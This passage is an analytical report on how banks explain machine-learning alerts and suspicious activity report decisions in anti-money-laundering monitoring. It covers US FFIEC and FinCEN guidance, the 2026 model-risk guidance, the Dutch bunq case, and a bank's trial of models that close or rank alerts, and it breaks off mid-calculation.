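# Explaining machine-learning alerts and suspicious activity decisions in banking

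## How a bank alert becomes a suspicious activity report

Money laundering means handling criminal proceeds in a way that hides where they came from. Governments require banks to help detect it. The international framework rests on the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body. In *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, Jensen and Iosifidis (2023) summarise the framework as requiring banks to know who their customers are and how risky they are, and to monitor and report suspicious behaviour. Banks send these reports to a national financial intelligence unit (FIU), which analyses them and passes useful material to the police. In the United States, the FIU is FinCEN, part of the Treasury, and the confidential document a bank sends it is called a suspicious activity report (SAR).

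A large bank processes millions of transactions every day, so it uses software to raise alerts, which are notices that somebody should review a customer's activity. People handle the steps after that. Traditional software applies fixed rules that any employee can read. Many banks now add machine-learning models, which output a number. Analysts, supervisors and FIUs want a reason that a person can state and check. The number may not come with one, and a reason supplied afterwards may not be the one the model used.

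### From deposit to report

In an invented example, the owner of a corner shop in an American town deposits the day's cash takings at the bank every weekday, about $1,000 at a time. One spring the deposits rise to about $3,000 and stay there. The rival across the street may have closed, or someone may be adding the proceeds of drug sales to the takings, and the deposits would look the same in both cases.

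No single deposit comes near $10,000, the level above which a bank must generally report a cash deposit whatever its purpose, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. But the bank also runs a filter that adds up smaller deposits. FFIEC, the council of US federal banking supervisors, has a manual for examiners, the officials who inspect banks' controls. Its chapter *Suspicious Activity Reporting* gives an example that fits the shop, in which deposits of around $3,000 add up to $30,000 over fifteen days. After ten weekdays of the new takings, the filter raises an alert.

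An analyst opens the alert and reads the account history, the notes the bank made when the owner opened the account, and any earlier alerts. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) lists three possible results of this review: the activity has a benign explanation, it needs further monitoring, or it should become a case for deeper investigation. (AML stands for anti-money laundering.) The review ends with a disposition, which is the decision to close the alert, escalate it or report it.

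Suppose the analyst finds no sign of a new line of business and sees that most of the extra cash goes within two days to a company the shop had never paid before, so she escalates the alert. *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) describes the next steps at DNB, Norway's largest bank. Staff merge alerts about the same party into one case built around a main suspect, and experienced investigators examine the case and decide whether to report it. In US banks, the findings typically go to a person or committee that makes the final decision. Large banks may have a department for each step, while in a small bank the same employee may review the alert, research it and fill in the form.

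If the committee decides to file, the bank completes the SAR, including a free-text narrative that describes what happened and why it is suspicious. It has 30 calendar days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. Under FFIEC's guidance, this period starts when a review finds the activity suspicious in the legal sense, not when the alert is raised, because an inheritance or a house sale can set off the same filters. The bank does not have to investigate or prove a crime, which is law enforcement's job, and it must not tell the shopkeeper about the report. He keeps banking there, and if the pattern continues, the bank may file another report.

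### Why a scenario explains itself

The filter that caught the shop is a scenario, a fixed if-then rule. The Dutch Banking Association's 2026 white paper, *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, gives a very simple example, which raises an alert if a cash deposit exceeds €10,000. The shop's rule works the same way, except that it adds up deposits over a time window. The condition that triggers the alert also explains it, and the analyst can confirm it by adding up the ten deposit slips. Because the explanation doesn't have to be produced by a separate method, it cannot differ from what the rule computed.

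The rule explains why the alert fired, but not why someone chose $30,000 as the threshold. FFIEC expects a bank's management to be able to explain both its filtering criteria and its thresholds. A rule can also be easy to read and still work badly. In the manual's example, a bank's filter for structuring (splitting cash into smaller deposits to avoid the reporting limit) flags only daily cash above $10,000, so it misses customers who deliberately stay just below that amount. Nor does meeting the rule's conditions establish suspicion, because an honest, busy shop can reach $30,000 in fifteen days.

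Also, only people inside the bank can read the reason for an alert. Banks set their own thresholds and keep them confidential because a launderer who knew them could stay below them. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) looked for signs of this at Spar Nord, a Danish bank, and found none. The distribution of transactions did not change when the bank changed a threshold.

### How many alerts are false

A long-standing complaint about scenarios is that most of their alerts don't lead to a suspicious activity report. Figures above 95% are widely cited, but the evidence for them is uneven.

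The better figures come from individual banks' records. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021) uses roughly half a million alerted transfers from an unnamed bank, covering about a year. Fewer than 3% of the alerted accounts counted as suspicious, so over 97% were false positives. In the DNB data, which run from 2014 to 2016, the bank had reported 750 of 16,942 alerted transactions, or 4.4%, although Jullum and colleagues had thinned the sample so that each case appeared only once. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a US data set in which the institution reported 34 of 6,113 alarms, or about 0.6%.

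*Getting to Effectiveness* is a survey of 19 large US banks by the Bank Policy Institute, their own trade body, which has an interest in showing that the present system wastes effort. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, about four for every hundred alerts. This ratio is not a success rate, since one report can cover several alerts and some reports begin with a tip from an employee. Estimates of the share of alerts that are false are rougher still. Eddin and colleagues repeat a range of 95–98% from a 2021 policy report, and Jensen and Iosifidis, citing another work, write that over 98% of alarms "can be" false. *Swedish Financial Sector Struggles To Harness AI Amid Skills Shortage* (2025), a press release from the consultancy Advisense, gives 85–95%.

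In the bank records, a "false" positive is an alert that did not lead to a report, which doesn't show that the customer was innocent. If analysts close alerts too hastily, the false-positive rate rises even though the software hasn't changed. None of these figures covers launderers who never raised an alert. The figures are also shares of alerts, whereas statisticians use "false positive rate" to mean the share of legitimate cases that a system wrongly flags. At the banks whose records researchers have seen, well over nine in ten alerts seem to end without a report, and the share that point to real laundering is unknown.

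EY (2024) interviewed bank representatives between October 2023 and May 2024 and found that 43% of the institutions used machine learning in detection, but that rules remained dominant and effectiveness was not improving significantly. EY (2025) still lists high false-positive rates among the main problems of Nordic banks.

### What a model computes instead

A machine-learning model starts from features, or measured inputs. For the shop, these might include the cash deposited in the past month, the ratio of that sum to the usual monthly amount, the number of companies it has paid for the first time, and the number of earlier alerts. Eddin and colleagues generated around 400 features from the amounts that each account sent and received. They calculated sums, averages, extremes and counts over windows from one day to two months, and compared short windows with long ones. They then kept about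 100 of these features. The DNB model used about 1,100, including the customer's age group, nationality and industry, and two months of transactions broken down by currency and type.

The model turns all of these into one score. In the notation of Jensen and Iosifidis, with x for the list of features and y = 1 for activity that the bank should report, the model estimates

F(x) = P(y = 1 | x),

the probability of y = 1 given x, and the system raises an alert when F(x) ≥ ε. The threshold ε is the bank's choice. A lower one catches more of the activity worth reporting and gives the analysts more to read.

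How F works depends on the type of model. Jullum and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees. Each tree is a short chain of yes-or-no tests (cash deposits above some amount, customer for less than some number of years) that ends in a small positive or negative number. The training software adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model then sums the trees' numbers and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. The final DNB model averages the outputs of ten such sets of trees.

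No single condition set off the alert, although a patient engineer could trace the shop's data through every test. The tripled cash may raise the score a lot in one tree and hardly at all in another, depending on the account's age or the outcome of the shop's earlier alerts. As a result, according to the Dutch Banking Association, a model by default gives no inherent explanation of why a particular client receives a particular score.

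### What the labels record

In supervised learning, the trees are fitted to past examples with labels, the known answers that the model should reproduce. Ideally, the labels would record whether each customer laundered money, but a bank rarely finds out whether a suspect was guilty, as Jullum and colleagues observe. According to the American Bankers Association (ABA), a bank that submits a SAR typically "hears nothing more". GAO found that comprehensive, government-wide data on the outcomes of money-laundering cases do not exist, so the authorities could not easily supply the labels either.

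So the label is the bank's own earlier decision. The Dutch white paper mentions three labels in use: whether staff escalated the matter internally, whether the bank filed a SAR, and whether it ended the relationship with the client. It adds that there is "no gold standard" and that the later decisions in this series are not necessarily more accurate labels. Labels also come late. In mobile money, confirmed reports arrive months after the event, according to *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026). Eddin and colleagues wanted to use links to known suspicious accounts as a feature, but investigators would not yet have supplied the recent labels, so the team had to test a version that used a model's provisional guesses instead.

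Jullum and colleagues accept the substitution. They argue that the bank's task is to sort transactions into suspicious and not suspicious, and that whether a court later convicts anyone is in principle irrelevant. This seems right about the bank's job, but it leaves open how good the bank's past decisions were. If analysts spent years escalating cash-heavy shops and clearing consultancies with foreign accounts, a model fitted to their decisions will score shops high and consultancies low. Transactions that never raised an alert are usually labelled legitimate in the training data, though nobody reviewed them. A completely accurate explanation of a shop's score would therefore describe its resemblance to customers the bank once reported, perhaps wrongly.

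Unsupervised learning needs no labels. It is used here mainly for anomaly detection, which looks for activity that differs from that of other customers. One common method, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random points on random features and treats a customer who is isolated after only a few splits as an outlier. If few corner shops triple their cash, this one will stand out. *JevRisk* (2026) points out that such detectors score how unusual the activity is, not whether it fits the customer's profile. A legitimate event such as an inheritance can therefore also score as unusual. The quality of these detectors is also hard to judge. Jensen and Iosifidis found that studies of unsupervised methods often contain little evaluation. They cite a comparison on bitcoin transactions in which all seven unsupervised techniques did substantially worse than a supervised model, though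 that result may not apply to bank accounts.

### Four things that "explain it" can mean

People who ask a bank to explain an alert may want quite different things.

| Question | Who needs the answer | An answer for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Why this alert? | The analyst who opens it | Small cash deposits came to $30,000 in fifteen days |
| Why this disposition? | The decision maker, and later an examiner | The file shows no new business, and the cash left at once for an unfamiliar company |
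| Why this report? | The FIU and the police | A narrative of who paid in what, where it went, and why a shop like this would not normally do so |
| How does the whole system behave? | Examiners and the bank's managers | Which customers the scenarios and models catch, which they miss, and why the thresholds are where they are |

The FFIEC manual calls separately for documented reasons for filing or not filing, a narrative that gives the basis for the report, and filtering criteria that management can explain. A notice at the start of the manual refers examiners to newer guidance, from January 2021 and October 2025, on documenting decisions not to file. The manual also directs examiners to focus on whether the decision process works, because the choice to file is "an inherently subjective judgment".

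The answers can differ within a single case. The shop's alert came from a total of cash deposits, but the decision to escalate depended mainly on where the money went next, which the scenario did not cover. Explaining the alert correctly would therefore not adequately explain the report.

If a model replaces the scenario, the alert might reach the analyst with a score of 0.97. This means the shop is 97% likely to be laundering money only if the score is calibrated, so that 97% of cases with this score turn out positive, and if "positive" means laundering. Neither is safe to assume. Jullum and colleagues trained one version of their model without the alerts that staff had dismissed, which is a common practice. When they tested it on alerts alone, the mean squared gap between score and outcome was 0.655, against 0.047 for a version trained on every kind of transaction. Scoring every alert zero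 would have given about 0.06. This first version still ranked alerts better than chance, but it must have given high scores to most of the alerts that the bank had not reported.

Even if the model were well calibrated, a score of 0.97 would mean only that the bank reported about 97% of the cases with similar scores. The analyst cannot tell from the score whether to look at the deposits, the transfers or the age of the account. The committee cannot record the score as its reason for filing, and an investigator at the FIU would learn nothing about the shop from reading it.

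## What must be explained, to whom and under which rules

If a bank gives an analyst only an alert score, such as 0.97, she has nothing to check, but the bank has not necessarily broken a rule. In the United States, the duty to report suspicious activity concerns what the customer did. How the bank's software flagged the customer falls mostly under supervisors' guidance, which has less force than law. Some of what banks do beyond that comes from habit or caution.

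### Law, guidance and custom

Under the legal test summarised in the FFIEC manual, a bank must file a SAR on transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve crime, that the customer designed them to evade the reporting rules, or that they make no sense for this customer and the bank "knows of no reasonable explanation" after examining the facts. The law therefore calls for an explanation of the shopkeeper's cash rather than the model's score. A high score may prompt someone to look for an innocent reason, but it can't replace that search.

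In an FAQ issued on 9 October 2025, FinCEN and four other federal agencies said that cash transactions at or near $10,000 do not oblige a bank to file a suspicious activity report unless it has reason to think the customer is trying to avoid the reporting limit (FinCEN, 2025). If a model scores a customer high mainly because of deposits just under $10,000, the bank could explain that score perfectly and still have no grounds for a report.

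The legal duties that come closest to covering the model are about records. A bank must keep each SAR and its supporting documentation for five years, and it must provide the documentation to FinCEN, law enforcement or its supervisor on request, without a subpoena. According to FFIEC, supporting documentation includes every record that helped the bank decide that the activity required a report. If the analyst looked at the shop's transfers because the system displayed a reason code (a short phrase that names a main contributor to the score), the code would seem to belong in the file, although FFIEC does not discuss this case. If the code misdescribed the score, the bank would be keeping a false account of how it reached its decision.

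An American lender must give reasons to an applicant it turns down, but a bank customer does not see the reasons for a suspicious activity report or even learn that the report exists. Federal law also protects the bank from civil suits over what it reported. Anyone who checks the bank's reasons therefore works for the bank or for the authorities.

Supervisory guidance has less authority than law. For detection models, it consists mainly of the FFIEC's manual and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators. In these documents, the agencies describe what a bank "should" do or what counts as "sound practice".

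Banks can also mistake custom for law. In October 2000 FinCEN suggested, as a "general rule of thumb", that a bank file another report at least every 90 days while suspicious activity continued. By FinCEN's own account, people came to read this as a duty to review the customer separately after every report. It took FinCEN until its 2025 FAQ to write that no such duty exists.

### What each audience needs

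The table below draws on one published by the Dutch Banking Association, which lists who needs which explanation of a monitoring model. It adds the FIU and gives the source of each demand in the United States. A risk owner is a manager responsible for controlling a particular laundering risk, and a validator is a specialist who tests a model independently of the people who built it.

| Audience | Task | What they need | Source of the demand |
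|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Find out whether the activity has an innocent explanation | The features behind this score, in terms she can check against the account | Mostly custom; the law requires her bank to examine the facts, not the score |
| Risk owner | Show that the bank covers the risk | When the model raises alerts and when it doesn't, overall and in single cases | Guidance: management should be able to explain criteria and thresholds |
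| Validator | Find the model's errors and limits | Design, training data, code, test results, and explanations of single scores and of the whole model | Guidance on model risk |
| Examiner | Judge whether the bank's process works | Documented criteria, and a trail from an alert to its disposition | Law for SARs and supporting records, guidance for the rest |
| FIU | Understand the conduct and decide what to do with it | A narrative about the customer | Law for filing, with guidance on what the narrative should contain |

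The Dutch Banking Association groups regulators with developers and validators as people who need a technical understanding of the model and its code. Under FFIEC's procedures, however, an examiner asks whether someone independent has validated the programming and then spends most of the time on alerts, decisions and reports. The FIU has little use for information about the model.

An explanation that misstates the model's calculation would harm some of these people more than others. A reason code that wrongly attributes the score to the shop's transfers may still help the analyst if she finds something odd in them. The same error would completely mislead the validator, who is checking the model itself. It could also mislead the risk owner. The Dutch white paper proposes that banks estimate how many alerts each laundering risk produces by adding up the contributions of the related features,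 so errors in those contributions would give the bank a wrong picture of its own coverage.

### What an American examiner looks at

On explanation, the FFIEC mainly says that management should document and "be able to explain filtering criteria", the thresholds, and how both suit the bank's risks. It also says that someone independent should validate the system's method and effectiveness, and that the bank should restrict who can change the settings. Senior management or the compliance officer should generally approve changes.

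The wording fits scenarios best, but the same chapter also covers what FFIEC calls intelligent systems, which adapt over time and compare a customer with a peer group. It sets no separate standard for them. A bank using a model with 1,100 features, like the one at the Norwegian bank DNB, can easily meet only part of the requirement. Management can defend the threshold, which is a single number, by showing what lies just above and just below it, and can list and justify each feature. But nobody chose how the features combine, because the training software derived that from past cases. The bank can only describe the combination afterwards, and the description may be incomplete.

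A bank can't justify an alert threshold solely by its staffing, for example by saying that the threshold yields 200 alerts a week and its analysts can review 200. Under the FFIEC examination procedures, examiners verify that there are enough staff to review the alerts, but the agencies add that the volume of alerts should not be "tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels".

Examiners may begin by mapping the bank's process and then follow an alert through it. For the corner shop, they would start with the rule that fired, read what the analyst wrote, and follow the escalation and the committee's decision through to the SAR. If a model replaced the rule, they would start with the score. If the bank has kept no record of which version of the model produced the score and from what data, they can trace the alert back only as far as the analyst's review.

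The procedures also contain a test that needs no explanation of the model. Examiners pick a sample of accounts, review two or three months of statements for unusual activity, and then check whether the bank's system had detected it. The result does not depend on how opaque the model is or how good its reason codes are.

When the system has missed something, examiners look for the underlying cause, so the bank needs to explain why there was no alert. The usual tools are poor at this. The Dutch Banking Association warns that banks cannot use score explanations to work out which laundering risk a missed case belonged to, because the score is too low to reflect the behaviour meaningfully. It recommends that analysts make this judgement manually.

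FFIEC is more lenient about individual decisions. If a bank has an established process, followed it, and decided not to file, examiners should not criticise the decision unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. They also generally should not criticise how the bank interprets the facts in a narrative, only whether the narrative is complete and makes clear why the activity is suspicious.

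### The model guidance of April 2026

The Federal Reserve issued the revised guidance as letter SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026, jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It replaces the general model guidance of 2011 (SR 11-7) and a 2021 statement on managing risk in anti-money-laundering models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew the model-risk booklet from the OCC's handbook. The revised guidance has no section on money laundering, so detection models now fall under the same general principles as every other model.

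The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and deterministic rules that don't rely on such theories in their design or use. The definition covers a set of boosted trees but not the shop's $30,000 filter. A scenario whose threshold came from statistical analysis of past alerts is harder to classify.

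The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". They say a bank's ordinary risk management should still guide how it controls such tools. If a bank used boosted trees to score the shop and a language model to write up the reasons for the analyst, the guidance would cover the score but not the write-up, even though the analyst is likely to take the write-up for the explanation.

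The agencies present interpretability as one option for assessing conceptual soundness, the part of validation that examines whether a model's design makes sense. They write that evaluating the theory behind a model's construction may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. They do not define interpretability measures, require a reason for each score, or give a method for checking that a measure reflects what the model computed.

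Outcomes analysis, another part of validation, compares a model's outputs with what happened in the world. It is a better substitute for interpretability in lending than in laundering detection. A lender eventually learns who defaulted, while the "outcome" for a detection model is usually the bank's own earlier decision. A model that has copied the analysts' old mistakes will therefore do well on that comparison, and examining which features drive its scores is one of the few ways to find those mistakes.

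Other parts of the text encourage banks to understand their models. The agencies regard models that help meet regulatory requirements, which would include detection models, as generally riskier than others, and they want closer oversight of models that a bank rates as material. They call for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to bring about changes. A bank that buys its model may not receive the code, but it should still understand the design and the development data and keep checking the results.

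The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they state that non-compliance with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, however, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore could not fault a bank merely because its validators used no interpretability measures, but could fault it for failing to file required reports because nobody understood what its model did not account for.

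In April 2026 the OCC announced that the agencies would soon request information on model risk, particularly banks' use of AI. The same month, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule on anti-money-laundering programmes that would favour effectiveness over "mere technical compliance". Once a bank had properly set up its programme, bank regulators could bring certain supervisory or enforcement actions only for the most serious deficiencies in how it ran the programme, and they would have to consult FinCEN first. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the proposal discusses machine learning and generative AI and says innovation can help show effectiveness. Comments closed on 9 June, and in late August the accounting firm BDO still listed the rule as a proposal. If FinCEN adopts it in this form, gaps in a bank's model documentation will probably matter less in themselves, and evidence that the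 model finds reportable activity will matter more.

### Decisions not to file

The American sources contradict each other on whether banks are expected to document a decision not to file. Under the FFIEC manual, banks should document their reasons for not filing as well as for filing. In the 2025 FAQ, FinCEN and the banking agencies say that banks are neither required nor expected to document decisions not to file, and that FinCEN had only ever encouraged the practice. If a bank chooses to do so anyway, a short statement will usually suffice, with more detail for complex investigations.

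The manual's opening notice defers to the FAQ on this point, so the FAQ should prevail. But the separate FFIEC procedures did not reflect the FAQ as of December 2025. Examiners using them would still check whether a bank has procedures for documenting decisions not to file, and would sample its decisions to see "whether documentation is adequate". A compliance officer who reads both the FAQ and the procedures will therefore probably keep documenting decisions not to file.

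Under the FAQ, an employee need not record why she decided against filing a report, so a bank that lets a model close low-scoring alerts presumably need not give the authorities a written reason for each closure. However, the agencies did not address automatic closure, and they repeat that a bank's controls must be reasonably designed to identify and report suspicious activity. A bank would have to show that the model as a whole meets that standard.

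Writing less also makes the next model's training data worse, because analysts' closures serve as its labels. An analyst may close an alert because she learned that the shop had taken over a rival's customers, or because she found nothing in the time she had. Without notes, both cases enter the training data as "not suspicious", and nobody can later tell them apart.

### bunq and the Dutch central bank

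A Dutch court has had to decide how far a supervisor, the Dutch central bank De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), may dictate the method used by bunq, a bank that operates through an app. This DNB has no connection to the Norwegian bank with the same initials.

bunq gave each new retail customer the same "regular user profile", which it had derived from customer data with the help of AI. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, a law firm's account of the case, gives examples of its limits: an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of at most €10,000. When a customer no longer fitted, bunq asked questions and adjusted the profile if necessary. The central bank held that this was not a proper inquiry into why the customer wanted an account. It added that bunq could not spot unusual transactions if it had assigned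 everyone the same profile. In 2019 it instructed bunq to do things differently.

On 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for economic administrative law, rejected both objections. The law requires a bank to establish the purpose of the relationship but does not prescribe how, and the tribunal accepted bunq's method. Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed* explains that the objection about monitoring failed because it rested on the same complaint as the first, about how bunq gathered information.

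bunq lost other points. The tribunal upheld findings that it had not properly investigated the source of customers' funds and had broken the rules on politically exposed persons, such as ministers and their families. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) adds a third breach, over establishing who ultimately owns a customer company, which Allen & Overy do not list among the findings upheld.

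The tribunal held that where the law sets an open standard, a bank may choose its method, and a supervisor who objects has to prove that the method breaks the law. This is narrower than the victory for AI that the press described. Vixio's *'A Historic Day'* (2022) reported that the tribunal had ruled for bunq "over the use of artificial intelligence". The case did not depend on whether bunq could explain a particular alert, but bunq did have to explain its system. According to the news site Silicon Canals, it set out how the method works and why it keeps the risk of laundering low. A bank unable to do that would have been in a weaker position, even with the burden of proof on the supervisor.

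The central bank, DNB, later fined bunq €2.6 million for serious deficiencies between January 2021 and May 2022 (*Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence*, 2025). Payment Expert's *DNB fines bunq $3 million for AML monitoring failures* (2025) reports that the fine concerned four high-risk customer files in which bunq had not sufficiently followed up on its monitoring alerts. bunq objected, arguing among other things that it uses advanced technology, but the complaint was about how the bank handled alerts it already had.

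Customers seeking an explanation have had less success. According to the Dutch Banking Association, a court confirmed in a further case involving bunq that anti-money-laundering duties can outweigh an individual's request for a detailed account of a model. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, provides a basis for automated decisions, subject to safeguards, and limits what banks must reveal to individuals. The association interprets the EU's AI Act as not classing these systems as high-risk, so that its strictest duties do not apply. The association represents banks and acknowledges that the right level of transparency is still under discussion.

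### What Dutch banks and supervisors told researchers

*Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) draws on 13 interviews at three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. The interviews covered consumer credit, credit risk and money laundering. One of the four researchers worked at the central bank.

The authority that enforces the Dutch anti-money-laundering law said it had no requirements about the type of AI, provided that the bank could properly explain it, both internally and to the authority. It had not defined a sufficient explanation and judged each case individually. It wanted explanations for reasons of control rather than ethics, because a bank that cannot explain how its systems work may not be in control of its operations, and so is not managing its risks. This position is close to the FFIEC's sentence about filtering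 criteria, but the Dutch authority applied it expressly to AI.

This left banks a lot of freedom in detecting money laundering compared with credit risk. For credit risk, one supervisor said a bank must run a new model in the background for at least three years before approval, and banks mostly used logistic regression, a simple method that gives each input a fixed weight. In money laundering detection, the need to explain had not stopped anyone from using complex models. One bank showed its investigators the features that contributed most to each flag. Another combined rules with a model that filtered out the rules' false alarms, a model that scored customers, and an anomaly detector. It reported fewer false positives and fewer missed cases than before, but the researchers did not test this claim.

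The main finding was that supervisors and banks had different expectations. The researchers listed ten kinds of information that might support an explanation, from the reasons for a particular outcome to the names of the people accountable, and asked which ones mattered to supervisors. For money laundering, the supervisors marked all ten. One bank marked nine and partly agreed with the tenth. The other marked only four, and the six it rejected included the reasons for a particular outcome and the data behind it.

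For money laundering, the evidence for this gap comes from one bank, which is thin support for a general claim about the industry. Kuiper and colleagues suggest that the bank staff they met may have known the law less well than the supervisors did, and that supervisors may ask for everything because nobody has yet translated the law into precise requirements. The interviews also predate the use of language models for drafting. Still, the study suggests a useful distinction. The bankers tended to think of explaining the model, meaning how inputs lead to a score. The supervisors wanted the bank to explain the whole arrangement around it, including who is responsible for the data, how feedback returns to the developers and how the people who give explanations learn to do so.

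### Do banks read too much into the demand?

Explanations are needed largely because mistakes are hard to catch without them. An investigator can check a stated reason against the account, but can only accept or ignore a score. An auditor who reviews a decision three years later has only the file. Validators cannot rely on outcomes to test the system, because the recorded outcomes are mostly the bank's own opinions. Customers can't appeal against a report they don't know about, so only the managers responsible for the system are in a position to notice if it treats corner shops, for example, unfairly.

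One objection is that banks demand more explanation than any authority has asked of them, which takes staff time and keeps them from deploying some models. The American texts of 2025 and 2026 give this considerable support. The agencies had to state in writing that banks need not document decisions not to file, and promise not to criticize banks for departing from the model guidance. If well over nine in ten alerts lead to no filing, writing long notes on each of them takes time that analysts could spend on the rest.

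The objection is a strong argument against requiring paperwork for single decisions, but a much weaker one against expecting a bank to account for its system. FFIEC still holds that expectation, the Dutch authority stated it explicitly, and the footnote in SR 26-2 leaves room to enforce it when ignorance of a model leads to a breach. Supervisors are also partly responsible for banks' caution. Kuiper and colleagues describe a standoff in which banks hold back because they don't know what supervisors will allow, while supervisors wait to see a working system before they decide. Their interviewees proposed that the two sides talk earlier, while the bank is still developing the model.

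Banks also sometimes explain too little. The bank that ticked four boxes out of ten expected its supervisors to want less than they did. A bank can easily make both mistakes, by writing a careful note on every closed alert but having no good account of which customers its model tends to miss. An examiner who finds unreported activity in a sampled account will ask about those customers.

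## Deciding whether the model sorts alerts, closes them or raises them

What a bank has to explain depends partly on where in the process it uses the model. Suppose the model gives the corner shop a score of 12 out of 100. If the bank uses scores to rank alerts, the shop's alert goes to the bottom of the queue and an analyst reaches it eventually. If the bank closes low-scoring alerts automatically, no analyst opens it. If the bank has switched off its scenarios and relies on the model to raise alerts, the model doesn't raise one for the shop.

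A triage model scores only what scenarios have already flagged, and it ranks or closes those alerts. A primary detector scores every customer in its scope and raises alerts itself.

| What the model does | Explanation owed | Who answers for the decision | Error that goes unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks alerts | The scenario's condition, plus the meaning of the priority if analysts can see it | The analyst who closes or escalates the alert | A reportable alert that ranks low and gets a late or hasty review |
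| Closes the lowest-scoring alerts | Evidence that very few of them would have led to a report | The people who built the model and those who approved the cut-off | A reportable alert that nobody opens |
| Raises alerts | The features behind each score, and which kinds of laundering the model covers | The analyst for each alert, and the risk owner for customers the model never flags | A launderer whose score stays below the threshold |

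The bank itself answers to the authorities in all three cases. The third column shows who inside the bank has to justify the decision.

### One bank's trial of closing and ranking

*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) describes how staff at an unnamed European bank responded when it tried using the same model both to close alerts and to rank them. Gerlings attended the team's daily meetings and held 23 interviews between August 2020 and August 2021 with developers, validators, investigators, risk staff and the capacity planners who hand out alerts.

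The bank kept using its 70 to 100 scenarios to raise alerts. A random forest then gave the alerts from selected, less complex scenarios a score from 1 to 100. The trees in a random forest are independent of one another, unlike boosted trees.

In version A, the system closed the lowest-scoring alerts, within the bank's risk appetite (the amount of risk its management has agreed to accept). This cut the investigators' workload by about 20%, but the alerts that remained were more complex. Investigators never saw the closed alerts, although a dedicated team checked them during the trial. Alerts arrived in monthly batches, and one investigator liked version A because without it the bank risked needing too many people for the first 10 to 12 days and having nothing for them to do afterwards.

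The 20% measures work saved. Gerlings and Constantiou do not report how many reportable alerts the model closed, if any. Similar figures from other banks can measure something different. AML Intelligence, a trade news site, quotes the software vendor SymphonyAI on a 20% drop in alerts at the British lender Metro Bank. That drop came from grouping alerts about the same customer, which doesn't require judging whether an alert is harmless.

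Investigators at the European bank wrote a comment describing the outcome when they closed an alert, but an alert closed under version A carried only the model's score. This caused little trouble until someone needed to reopen the alert, for example because a case investigator was looking at the same customer later or an auditor had asked about a single decision. One investigator said the main risk was having to reinvestigate such alerts. The technical staff differed on what they could explain. One data scientist said the team had an explanation that would satisfy an auditor but be no use to investigators. In another interview, a data scientist admitted that the team might not be able to fully explain why the model closed some alerts and left others open.

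An American bank might not need the missing comment for its examiner, given the October 2025 FAQ on decisions not to file. But the case investigator would still need it if the shop came up again a year later, because she would find an earlier alert with a score of 12 and no record of whether anyone had asked about the cash.

In version B, the system labelled each alert high, medium or low priority but closed none of them. The planners sent out the high-priority alerts first so that reports would reach the authorities sooner. Investigators could also see the labels, and one said that a high priority "influences me quite a bit". Another thought the labels might help some colleagues decide but could also bias them. A capacity planner did not know what a low score meant and worried that investigators would waste time puzzling over high scores. However, a planner asked the team to keep the score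 after hearing that an update might remove it.

The two versions also placed responsibility on different people. Under version A, the developers and data scientists had to justify the closures, and had technical tools for examining the model. Version B returned the decision to the investigators, who saw a score without an explanation. Gerlings and Constantiou suggest either hiding the score from investigators or explaining it in terms they use in their own work. Hiding it seems better for a bank that only wants to prioritise its queue, because the planners can still use the score and investigators can still see why the scenario raised the alert.

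The evidence that labels sway investigators is suggestive but thin. A few people at one bank described their own habits, and nobody compared decisions made with and without the label. Gerlings and Constantiou conclude that a low score leads to low effort, but establishing this would take a controlled experiment. If they are right, the resulting errors would be hard to notice, because when an investigator hurries through a low-priority alert and closes it, the next version of the model learns to score similar alerts low.

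The researchers had expected some distrust of the model but found none among investigators or planners. They suggest this was because the model reduced the work without interfering much in how people did the rest. The lack of distrust is good for adoption, but it also means a bank can't rely on investigators' scepticism to uncover the model's mistakes.

### What a sample of closed alerts can show

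According to the Dutch Banking Association, a model closes alerts on "a statistical argument", namely that the chance of such an alert leading to a SAR is below a chosen value. This argument is about a group of alerts and includes no finding about the shop. The association recommends including features that directly indicate risk or reassurance, such as weekly cash totals or a long, stable history, so that staff can see which signals led to a closure. The file then contains more than a number, but it still doesn't show that anyone looked for an innocent explanation.

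The bank therefore has to show that the alerts the model closed include very few reportable cases, so it has to review some of them. This is a form of below-the-line sampling, in which a bank reviews cases that scored under the threshold.

Suppose the bank closes 2,000 alerts in a month, draws 300 of them at random, and finds nothing to report. If a share p of the closed alerts were reportable, the probability of drawing 300 clean ones would be about

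(1 − p)^300.

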